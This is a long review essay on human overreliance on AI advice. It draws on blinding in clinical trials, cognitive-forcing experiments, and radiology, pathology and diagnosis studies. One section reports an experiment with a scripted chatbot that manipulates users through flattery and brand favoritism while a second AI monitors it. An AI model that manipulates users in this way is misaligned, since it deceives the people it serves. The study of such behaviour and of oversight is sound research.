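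Later work has not fully settled the matter. By 2024 researchers had pooled 43 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, and unblinded assessors exaggerated effects by an average of 29% (interval 8% to 45%). This is more an update than an independent replication, because it includes trials from the earlier studies. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, surveyed 41 studies of trial methods and concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes. They considered the effect on other outcomes uncertain. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) finds exaggeration in comparisons both between and within trials, but rates the between-trial evidence as low in certainty and the within-trial evidence as moderate.

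Yet *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024), which compared side effects in 858 drug trials, again found no difference when assessors were unblinded. The ratio was 1.00, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.07. The study did find differences when patients or care providers were unblinded, so its method could detect some biases. Assessors may have weaker expectations about side effects than about benefits.

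### How blinding fails

Assessors can often work out which treatment a patient received, even when researchers try to hide it. A scar may show that a patient had surgery, and side effects may reveal that a patient is taking a particular drug. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment. Patients may also tell assessors which group they are in. The plan for a trial of a traditional Chinese medicine for slipped discs, *Study Protocol* (2026), calls for staff to remind patients before each assessment not to mention their group, and for assessors to work apart from the treatment team. Similarly, in AI review, a reviewer can infer the AI's answer from a case's position if the software puts the cases that the AI rates most suspicious at the top of the list.

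An assessor who doesn't know which treatment a patient received may still be given biased information. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (2014) gives the example of a blinded committee that decides whether a patient suffered a harmful event, using a description written by an unblinded researcher. If the researcher understates the symptoms, the committee judges the understated version. A reviewer who reads an AI-written summary instead of the original document has the same problem, even if the AI's conclusion is hidden. Some committees also examine only the events that unblinded clinicians have reported, so they cannot find events the clinicians missed. Similarly, reviewers who check only the cases an AI has flagged cannot find the cases it missed.

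The usual test of blinding is to ask assessors to guess each patient's group. With two equal groups, blinded assessors should be right about half the time, and if they do better than chance, the blinding may have failed. In *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome*, van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to a stroke trial in which patients and doctors knew the treatment but assessors were not supposed to.

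A single percentage can be misleading, because an assessor who guesses "treated" for everyone will also be right half the time. Bang's blinding index avoids this by scoring each group separately:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "I don't know"

The blinding index runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives about 0. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back* (2024) reports values of 0.09 for treated patients and −0.10 for controls, which suggests that the blinding worked. One assessor scored 0.27 and −0.23, which fits a tendency to guess "treated" whichever group the patient is in, although with so few patients it could be chance. Another assessor answered "I don't know" every time.

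Assessors can often guess correctly who was treated even if no information leaked. Suppose a treatment works, and 60% of treated patients improve compared with 40% of controls. An assessor who guesses "treated" for everyone who improved and "control" for everyone else will be right 60% of the time with no other clue. The same problem would arise if reviewers were asked to guess a hidden AI answer, since a good reviewer will often guess a good AI's answer without having seen it.

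Many trials report too little for readers to judge whether blinding worked. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) examines 52 trials, of which 18 relied mainly on ratings by assessors or clinicians. All 18 reports describe the assessors as blind, but five do not explain how the researchers kept them blind. Of the 237 cancer trials, 50 did not report who read the scans for the main outcome or whether those readers were blind.

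### How much room the outcome leaves for judgment

Blinding should matter most when the assessor has to use judgment. The 2012 study gives this some support, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. However, the link between subjectivity and bias was not statistically significant in that study or in the later pool of 43 trials. A link would have been hard to detect in either, because none of the 21 trials in the 2012 study had a clearly objective outcome and 30 of the 43 later trials had highly subjective ones.

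Reading cancer scans takes some judgment, but radiologists follow standard criteria. Many trials compare readings by local doctors, who may know the treatment, with readings by blinded independent radiologists. According to *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (2023), two earlier studies found no apparent difference between the two sets of readings in the time until the cancer progressed. For tumor shrinkage, one of three studies found that local doctors overestimated the response, by 17.5%, and the other two found no overestimate. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* (2022) reports an overestimate in trials without a control group. The standard criteria may keep the bias small elsewhere. Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials*, point out that independent reading is complex and costly,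 so trials with clear criteria may have less reason to pay for it.

An organization that can hide the AI's answer on only some items should probably start with those that call for judgment, such as whether a post counts as hate speech. Reviewers can also make mistakes on clear-cut items if they see the AI's answer, because they can accept it without checking the item, whereas a trial assessor has to examine the patient even when they know the treatment. The participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong emissions figures even though they could see the company's own table.

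## Three forcing designs tested on a food-choice task

Cognitive forcing makes it harder for people to accept an AI's answer unchecked. Much of the research on its use in AI review builds on an experiment that Buçinca and colleagues published in 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be wrong a quarter of the time. People still cite the experiment as evidence that forcing works, though they sometimes claim it showed more than it did.

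The experiment grew out of disappointment with AI explanations. Designers had hoped that people would read an AI's reasons and notice when they were bad, but Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people seldom make that effort and instead decide whether to follow the AI from a general impression of its competence. An explanation can raise their trust merely by being there. The researchers therefore kept the explanations but changed how people encountered them.

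The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analyzed results from 199 of them. For each photo of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. They made each choice from a list of about ten options, so a random guess would be right about 10% of the time on the first choice and about 1% of the time on both.

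The AI listed the ingredients it recognized in the photo and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates. Its explanation gave each replacement's carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity, which was the number of flavor molecules the two foods share divided by the number found in either. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest. On a plate of chicken, beans and rice, for example, it might leave rice off its list and suggest replacing the beans. Anyone who compared the list with the photo could catch this.

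Some participants had no AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, either alone or with a statement of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three designs were the forcing functions:

- **Update:** participants made both choices unaided, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
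- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden unless participants clicked a button to see it.

The researchers had a different reason for each design. In the update design, they expected people to be curious about why the AI disagreed with them. They thought people might use the wait to form their own guess and then check the explanation against it. The button was a lighter form of forcing, based on the idea that people pay more attention to advice they have asked for. Each person worked under two designs, with 12 scored meals in each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12.

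### More corrections, but no gain in overall accuracy

On the meals that the AI got wrong, people without AI found the high-carbohydrate ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately found it only 8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With forcing, people found it 27% of the time, so forcing reversed a little under half of the drop from 49% to 8%.

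| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-carbohydrate ingredient** | | | |
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| **Ingredient and replacement together** | | | |
| Right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 30% | 26% |

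Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. In both groups, people chose a wrong ingredient other than the AI's about a quarter of the time, so those who rejected the AI's answer because of forcing mostly chose the right one.

These usually quoted figures are for the first of the two choices. On the full decision, forcing still raised the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, from 3% to 9%, but the drop in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant. Participants counted as following the AI on the full decision only if they took both its ingredient and its replacement, and far fewer did. The evidence that forcing reduces overreliance is therefore good for identifying the ingredient but weak for the full decision.

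Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the meals. It raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the meals the AI got wrong, but those were only a quarter of the total, so that gain adds less than five points to overall accuracy. Overall accuracy rose by one point, which implies that people with forcing did about five points worse on the meals the AI got right, at roughly 67% against 72%. Buçinca and colleagues don't report those two figures, and the gap may be chance, but one would expect some loss if forcing makes people doubt good advice as well as bad.

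Both groups also did worse than the AI alone, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Forcing is more useful when review is meant to catch the AI's errors than when the only goal is to get the most correct answers, particularly if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary correction.

The AI's mistakes in this experiment were unusually easy to check, and the participants were probably more attentive than average. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for picking ingredients that were not on the plate for more than 55% of the meals. This was sensible, but an organization with bored or hurried reviewers can't do the same. Most of the remaining participants still failed to notice a missing ingredient in a photo in front of them.

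### Was answering first better than waiting?

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, and the result for forcing comes from pooling them. Buçinca and colleagues therefore did not show that giving an unaided answer first, as the update design required, works better than waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

The results don't show that the three forcing designs are equally good either. Across the five designs with AI, participants made 663 decisions on meals the AI got wrong, or about 130 per design, from some 44 people each. Judging by the published standard errors, two forcing designs would have had to differ by around 14 percentage points to reach significance. The experiment would probably have missed a smaller advantage for answering first, which could still matter in practice.

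The pooled result also suggests that answering first may not stop people from switching to the AI's wrong answer. People in the update design first chose without AI, and judging by the no-AI group, about half of those choices were probably right on the meals where the AI was wrong. If the update group ended up near the 27% average for forcing, many of them gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one. Recording the first answer protects against this only if someone uses it, for instance by sending to adjudication every case where it differs from the AI's answer.

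In a 2022 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman asked what results like these teach us. She had noticed researchers recommending forcing functions for misinformation and computer security as well as for AI advice, and she was at first disappointed that interrupting people seemed to be enough. If a pause prevents bad decisions, people were presumably not thinking much beforehand. She found this less interesting than cases where people think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs. But she conceded that her reaction was somewhat unfair, because the problems matter and a large effect from a simple pause may mean there are more easy improvements to find.

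In a follow-up comment, Hullman proposed using the effect of a forcing function as a baseline for more elaborate aids, because it estimates how much people gain merely by paying attention. If a new kind of explanation helps no more than a pause does, its benefit may come only from making people pause.

By this standard, the wait design is the most informative part of the 2021 experiment, because it adds little except time. Neither of the other designs significantly outperformed it, so the results don't show that committing to an answer or asking for advice adds anything to the effect of the delay. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* later found that partial explanations, its form of forcing, reduced overreliance, but less than full explanations did.

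Some readers of Hullman's post thought she made the interventions sound too easy. One replied that people go through their days without interrupting themselves, and recalled driving 45 minutes to work without noticing anything. Another thought that stopping to think might be necessary but would almost never be enough. A third pointed out that some disinformation works by inviting people to raise questions, so a prompt to think would do little against it. This objection applies to AI review too, since a wrong answer backed by a plausible argument may survive a second look.

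### How unpopular was forcing?

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a news feature in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants disliked the forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues summarize their results similarly, saying that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, give this only limited support.

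| Agreement with the statement | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust this AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People rated forcing as significantly more complex than explanations. Their trust and preference ratings were slightly but not significantly lower with forcing, and they found the task no harder. They clearly preferred forcing to having no AI. The individual forcing designs did not differ significantly on any of these ratings, so the experiment can't show that any one design was both the most effective and the least popular.

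The reported trade-off rests on correlations. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. People who found the task harder did better at spotting the ingredient on meals where the AI was wrong. But these correlations could appear without any forcing, because someone who trusts an AI will tend to follow it, and so will be wrong more often when it is wrong. They don't show that a design has to be unpleasant to be effective.

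The added time is a more certain drawback, although Buçinca and colleagues did not list it among their outcomes. A 30-second wait is tolerable for a dozen meals. For a radiologist with 100 scans to read, it would add 50 minutes to the day unless they could study the scan while waiting. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where a model predicts that it will improve the decision, based on how uncertain the AI is and who is deciding. That would save time, but it would miss the cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

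### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who score high tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mostly help people already inclined to think, and so widen the gap between them and everyone else. They gave participants a four-item questionnaire and split them at the median score.

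People with a high need for cognition got 44% of full decisions right overall, compared with 23% for people with a low need. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right full decisions from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, though the low group's increase was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing helps people with a high need for cognition more than those with a low need.

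The two groups benefited almost equally, however, on the simpler judgment of spotting the ingredient. Forcing raised correct answers from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, and both gains were significant. The conclusion that forcing affects the groups differently depends on testing each group separately and finding a significant effect in only one, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the effects differ.

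The keen thinkers (the high group) were not less prone to overreliance either. With explanations alone, they followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% in the low group. The low group more often picked a different wrong ingredient, 38% of the time compared with 16% in the high group. Forcing reduced overreliance to 57% in the high group and 37% in the low group, but only the high group's drop was significant.

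The group with a high need for cognition gained most from forcing on the full decision, but also accounted for the dislike of it. Their trust fell significantly from 3.89 to 3.56 and their preference from 3.75 to 3.44, also a significant drop, while ratings in the low group hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a low need for cognition might accept a stricter intervention and benefit from it, but they did not test one.

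Other researchers have adopted the idea that support should depend on the person. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats need for cognition as a particularly relevant difference between users. It cites earlier findings that people who score high on this trait benefit more both from forcing and from explanations without a recommendation. An employer would need better evidence than a median split in one experiment before assigning reviewers to different procedures by personality score.

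### Biased advice and manipulative conversations

Forcing has done less well in some harder tasks. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2026) tested it on decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, made with recommendations from a biased AI. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (*AI Watchdog*, 2026), three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that the AI introduced among 373 participants. The failure was greatest among people with a low need for cognition, which fits the 2021 finding.

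The failure probably occurred because thinking longer doesn't expose this kind of error. In the food task, the evidence against the AI was in the photo. A biased assessment of one patient may look reasonable, because the bias shows only in a comparison of how the AI treats similar patients from different groups. A reviewer who sees one case at a time can't make that comparison, however long the software makes them wait.

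Changing the form of the advice worked better in an earlier experiment on mental health crises, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. The 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help, and their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged a feature of the case, without a recommendation, decisions stayed unbiased. No direct comparison has shown that flags work better than forcing, but a flag leaves the reviewer to decide, whereas a recommendation can simply be accepted.

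Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in another difficult setting, a long conversation with an AI that occasionally tries to manipulate the user. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot whose scripted tricks included flattery and favoring a brand. A second AI monitored the conversation. It warned some participants when it detected a trick, and explained the tricks to others beforehand. Half of each group also had to write a response, which was the forcing function.

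Without any intervention, people followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from the rate with no intervention or with the warning alone. Explaining the tricks in advance had no significant effect, with or without forcing. The experiment found no sign that making people write added anything to the warning, but each group had only 30 people, so forcing may have had a modest effect in either direction that the experiment could not detect.

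Participants rarely recognized the manipulation, even when they resisted it. They could flag suspicious messages, but 80% of them never flagged one that contained a trick. Participants flagged flattery only 4% of the time, yet they went along with it more than with any other trick. An organization that counts how often reviewers report problems could therefore miss an improvement in their decisions.

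Forcing also failed to improve doctors' oversight of a malfunctioning diagnostic AI in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. These failures suggest that the 2021 result depended on errors an attentive person could see, though they don't overturn it, since the tasks differ so much.

### Forcing functions for AI writing plans

Reviewers now often check long documents instead of single answers, and many AI tools show a plan of their steps before writing the document. A mistake in the plan can ruin everything that follows, so the plan is a natural place to make reviewers stop. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing functions for such plans in an experiment with 214 people.

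Participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a city council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any error. After reading both, participants rated how ready the work was, went through the forcing function, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the error, or correctly found none.

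One group answered a question about assumptions. They picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it, either from a list or in their own words. A second group answered a "what if" question. They chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance. Overreliance was lowest in that group, but the only significant difference was from the "what if" group, where it was highest. This supports choosing the assumptions question over the "what if" question, but no forcing design significantly reduced overreliance compared with clicking "Proceed".

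A regression in the appendix reverses the main results' ranking of the three groups. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the "what if" group. It also reverses the result for tasks, with people appearing more accurate on plans with errors than on plans without them. Both reversals would make sense if the regression had counted wrong answers as right, in which case it would favor the assumptions question. But the paper defines the measure the other way and does not explain the conflict, so the data need checking before anyone relies on the finding.

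If the main results are correct, comparing the two questions is informative in the way Hullman wanted. Both questions interrupted people and made them think about the plan, yet the outcomes differed, so attention alone can't explain the difference. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that people can find a plan's assumptions fairly easily by reading its steps, while a "what if" question requires them to imagine a different plan and work out its consequences. The experiment had no group that simply had to wait, so it can't show how much of any benefit a delay alone would have provided.

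Asking both questions did not help more than asking one, although participants rated the pair most helpful. The assumptions question was less mentally demanding than the pair, but overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. These prompts therefore seem to take little extra effort, though their benefit is uncertain.

The researchers also watched 12 other people use the prompts and interviewed them. Five of the 12 had gone to the draft first and paid less attention to the plan. Both questions led people back to the plan, and often to the source documents. One participant had skimmed a draft about product reviews, not knowing where to start checking it. The assumptions question led this person to a step where the AI seemed to rely on information missing from the documents. The same participant later said they would choose to have no prompt in an everyday tool, though they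 thought the assumptions question might be useful when they were less sure of the work.

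## Judging medical images before or after the AI

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 reliance experiments, 20 of which had laypeople as participants. Experts have settled ways of working and may respond differently to an AI's answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The AI, a set of eight image classifiers, is now outdated, but the experiment is still useful because the participants were doing much the same work as in their jobs, and the two groups of radiologists differed mainly in when they saw the AI's findings.

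Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs. For each image, they estimated the likelihood of 33 possible findings, marked each finding as present or absent, and could say that they would want a colleague's opinion. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and flagged with a red triangle any it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists worked in AI-first order, seeing the AI's output from the start. The other eight made provisional diagnoses, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's findings and could change their answers, much as in the update design of the food experiment.

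The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labeled the image earlier had marked it. They deliberately favored images on which those radiologists disagreed, so the answer counted as correct is doubtful in many cases.

### What the flags changed

The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the independent-first group. The gap looks small partly because only 7% of the findings were present, so everyone answered "absent" most of the time. On the findings the AI flagged, the AI-first group marked 71% as present and the independent-first group marked 65%.

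Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% cutoff gives a sharper test. A finding that the AI rates at 61% should hardly differ from one it rates at 59%, but only the first gets a red triangle. Radiologists in the AI-first group marked 48% of the findings just above the cutoff and 20% of those just below it, compared with 40% and 25% in the independent-first group. A regression that adjusts for the AI's confidence estimates a jump at the cutoff of 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the independent-first group. But the independent-first group made its diagnoses before seeing any flags and changed very few of them, so much of its 11-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the flags' influence than the 24-point jump.

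Seeing the AI's output first mostly affected how radiologists judged less serious findings. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, the AI-first group marked it 76% of the time and the independent-first group 65%. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists look more carefully when an animal's life may depend on the answer. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so someone should repeat it before a hospital relies on it.

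Anchoring on the AI made little difference to overall accuracy.

| | AI alone | AI-first | Independent-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Present findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Absent findings marked present | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| "Present" answers that were right | 52% | 42% | 39% |

The experiment was too small to detect differences of this size between the groups. The share of right answers is also a poor measure here, since someone who marked every finding absent would score 93%.

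Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most, where the reference answers are more trustworthy. When the AI was right about one of these, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time and the independent-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. This difference in correction rates favors independent-first judgment but is no larger than its standard error. Fogliato and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with laypeople that found little effect. In one by Green and Chen, giving a provisional prediction raised accuracy marginally, and one of Fogliato's own found no difference.

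The AI-first radiologists also agreed more with one another. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.55, compared with 0.49 in the other group. When two people read each scan as a safeguard, showing the AI's output to both could therefore make the second reading less independent.

### Time, confidence and usefulness

Answering first did not seem to take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But individual averages ranged from about one minute to over six, so the experiment could easily have missed a one-minute difference between the groups.

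The radiologists who answered first called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. The gap widened as the experiment went on, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. They also rated the AI's help with speed lower, at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group, a borderline difference (p = 0.05). The low speed rating is unsurprising, because an AI can't save much time for someone who has already finished the diagnosis.

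The two groups gave similar probabilities for the findings they marked but differed in when they asked for second opinions. When radiologists marked a finding the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time and the independent-first group 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, the AI-first group asked less often, 1% of the time compared with 3% for the independent-first group. These rates are uncertain because some radiologists never asked. They suggest that seeing the AI first made radiologists doubt themselves when it disagreed and reassured them when it agreed. The doubt is useful because it sends disagreements to adjudication, but the reassurance is dangerous when the radiologist and the AI are both wrong.

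### How often the provisional answers changed

The eight radiologists who answered first gave 10,560 provisional answers and changed 70 of them, or 0.7% of the total and about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they dropped a finding that it had not flagged.

Fogliato and colleagues do not report how many of these changes were right, but even if all of them were, they raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The published error rates indicate that at least two thirds of the flags this group finally rejected were false alarms, judged by the earlier radiologists' majority vote, so its members were usually right not to change those answers. But at least four fifths of the findings they marked without a flag were also absent, which is more than 70 false findings per radiologist. If the majority vote was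 right, dropping those would have helped a great deal, and the whole group dropped only 18.

### Mixing one's own estimate with the AI's

A percentage estimate can show that someone has moved part of the way towards the AI's answer, which a yes-or-no answer can't. Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells, first unaided and then two weeks later with AI help.

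The researchers fitted a regression that predicts each final estimate from the expert's earlier number and the AI's number. In effect, it finds the mix of the two that best reproduces what the experts wrote down:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

If an expert's first estimate was 20% tumor cells and the AI's was 40%, the mix comes to about 29%, leaving aside the constant. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumor cells, and with fewer it may miss a mutation that affects treatment. An expert who correctly estimated 20% and then raised the estimate to 29% would wrongly accept the sample as suitable.

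In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, which is the one that matters for this test. They went from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times, a net increase of nine errors.

Half of the estimates had a 10-second countdown. With the countdown, experts gave the AI's number a weight of 0.48 and their own a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.41 and 0.57 without the countdown. Relying more on the AI may be sensible when there is no time to look properly. AI help cut the average error from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points with the countdown and from 13.6 to 11.7 without the countdown, although the difference between those two gains could be due to chance.

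Rosbach and colleagues also fitted the regression separately for good and bad advice, counting advice as good if it was closer to the truth than the expert's own first estimate. The experts gave good advice a weight of 0.74 and bad advice a weight of 0.30, so they seem to have discounted bad advice but not ignored it.

All of these weights may overstate the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without AI. For example, an expert might first say 40% when the true share is 50% and the AI says 55%. If the expert looks again two weeks later, unaided, and says 48%, the estimate has moved 8 of the 15 points toward the AI's. That is a weight of 0.53, although the expert never saw the AI's number. A second estimate will often be nearer the truth when the first was far off, which is also when the AI's advice is most likely to count as good. Part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.30 could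 therefore appear even if the experts couldn't tell good advice from bad. The 0.30 for bad advice is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence of real anchoring.

The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine people who read brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without it. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experience may also lead people to reject good advice.

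### Why agreement doesn't measure reliance

A hospital that counts how often its radiologists agree with an AI can't tell from the count alone whether they followed the AI or reached the same conclusions by themselves. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) gives agreement rates for blood clots in the lungs. When the AI reported a clot, the radiologist did too 84.1% of the time, and when it reported none, the radiologist agreed 97.2% of the time.

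In the veterinary experiment, most of the agreement with the AI did not come from reliance on it. The independent-first group matched the AI on 89% of findings, and the group's revisions account for only about half a percentage point of that. These radiologists must therefore have agreed with the AI about 88% of the time before they saw its output. Most of the AI-first group's 91% agreement would presumably have occurred without the AI too.

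Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's lets researchers distinguish reliance from this kind of agreement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes this first answer in its definition of reliance, assuming that researchers know what the person would have predicted before seeing the AI's recommendation. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) that a first answer matching the AI's doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI, because they may have kept their own view. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance therefore use only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

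When nobody has recorded first answers, researchers can estimate reliance by comparing people who saw the AI's advice with people who didn't. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did this for some of the ten datasets it reanalyzed, four of which cover skin cancer or colonoscopy. For each case, it took the share of unaided people who disagreed with the AI as the share who could have switched, then measured how much smaller the disagreement was among people who saw the advice. If 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI and 30% of advised people do, a quarter of those who could have switched did so. This method estimates switching across a group, but it can't show which people changed their mind, and switches in opposite directions cancel out.

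First answers are not a perfect baseline either, because people may pick up an AI's tendencies over time. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 laypeople diagnose colds, flu and dengue fever with two versions of an AI, one trained on data with too many dengue cases. The researchers noticed that repeated use could influence even the answers people gave before seeing the AI's advice on a new case. An organization that wants to know how its reviewers would judge without AI may therefore need some reviewers who have not been using it.

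People also change answers simply because they look a second time. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) uses chest X-ray data from 227 radiologists, 35 of whom read 50 cases without AI and then reviewed the same cases with it. Comparing their two readings therefore mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look. Having some radiologists review the cases again without AI would separate the two effects, and the same control would have helped in the pathology experiment.

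### Do people defend their first answer?

One objection to independent-first judgment is that people who have committed to an answer will defend it and so reject good advice. Psychologists have found that people look for evidence that supports what they already think and are reluctant to abandon something they have put effort into. Fogliato and colleagues also cite a study by Kirkebøen and colleagues, in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret even though reversing it improved the results.

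People often reject good advice from AI. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, people whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's right answer only 34% of the time. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 80% of the time. By these figures, people would have been right in about 62% of these disagreements if they had always switched to the AI's answer, compared with about 52% for what they actually did. A second person who judged the cases unaided agreed with the AI's right answer 71% of the time, so the cases were not simply too hard for people.

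This doesn't show that commitment is the cause. People may reject advice because they believe they are right, and would do so whether or not they had written an answer down. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) points to overconfidence, which can make people too sure of their first assessment and too slow to revise it. The pathology experts had given their first estimates two weeks earlier and are unlikely to have felt bound by them, yet those estimates still predicted their final answers slightly better than the AI's estimates did.

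The veterinary experiment comes closest to testing whether radiologists reject the AI's findings out of commitment to their earlier answers, because the AI-first group had no earlier answer to defend. If commitment were the main reason, that group should have accepted nearly all the findings. It accepted 71%, only six percentage points more than the group that answered first. Some of that difference must be due to anchoring in the AI-first group, so commitment explains less than six points, at least among these radiologists and with an AI whose findings were wrong almost half the time.

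Results from other experiments differ on how firmly doctors hold to a first diagnosis. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who settled on a diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence then converged strongly with it, whereas *From Tool to Teammate* found that clinicians made better practical decisions when they saw a language model's opinion first. The work of reconsidering may matter as much as pride. The veterinary radiologists had to reopen a finished analysis of 33 findings, and they often spent little time on the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having people review only the findings on which they and the AI disagree, which would keep the first answer independent and make the second look much shorter.

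## Doctors using a language model as first or second opinion

The veterinary radiologists had good reason to keep their own answers because their AI was so often wrong. A language model that outscores doctors is a harder test of independent-first judgment, because doctors who move towards its answer will usually improve their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared using such a model as a first opinion with using it as a second opinion. The 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports the same scores.

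In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that doctors with ordinary access to a language model did no better than doctors without it, and worse than the model alone. That result led to the trial by Everett and colleagues, who thought a better way for doctors and the model to work together might help. They wrote a long prompt that told GPT-4 to analyze the case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, point out disagreements and critique each diagnosis.

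Seventy US doctors took part, nearly all in internal medicine and more than half still in training. They had an hour to work on up to six written cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have been trained on them. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. They then chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

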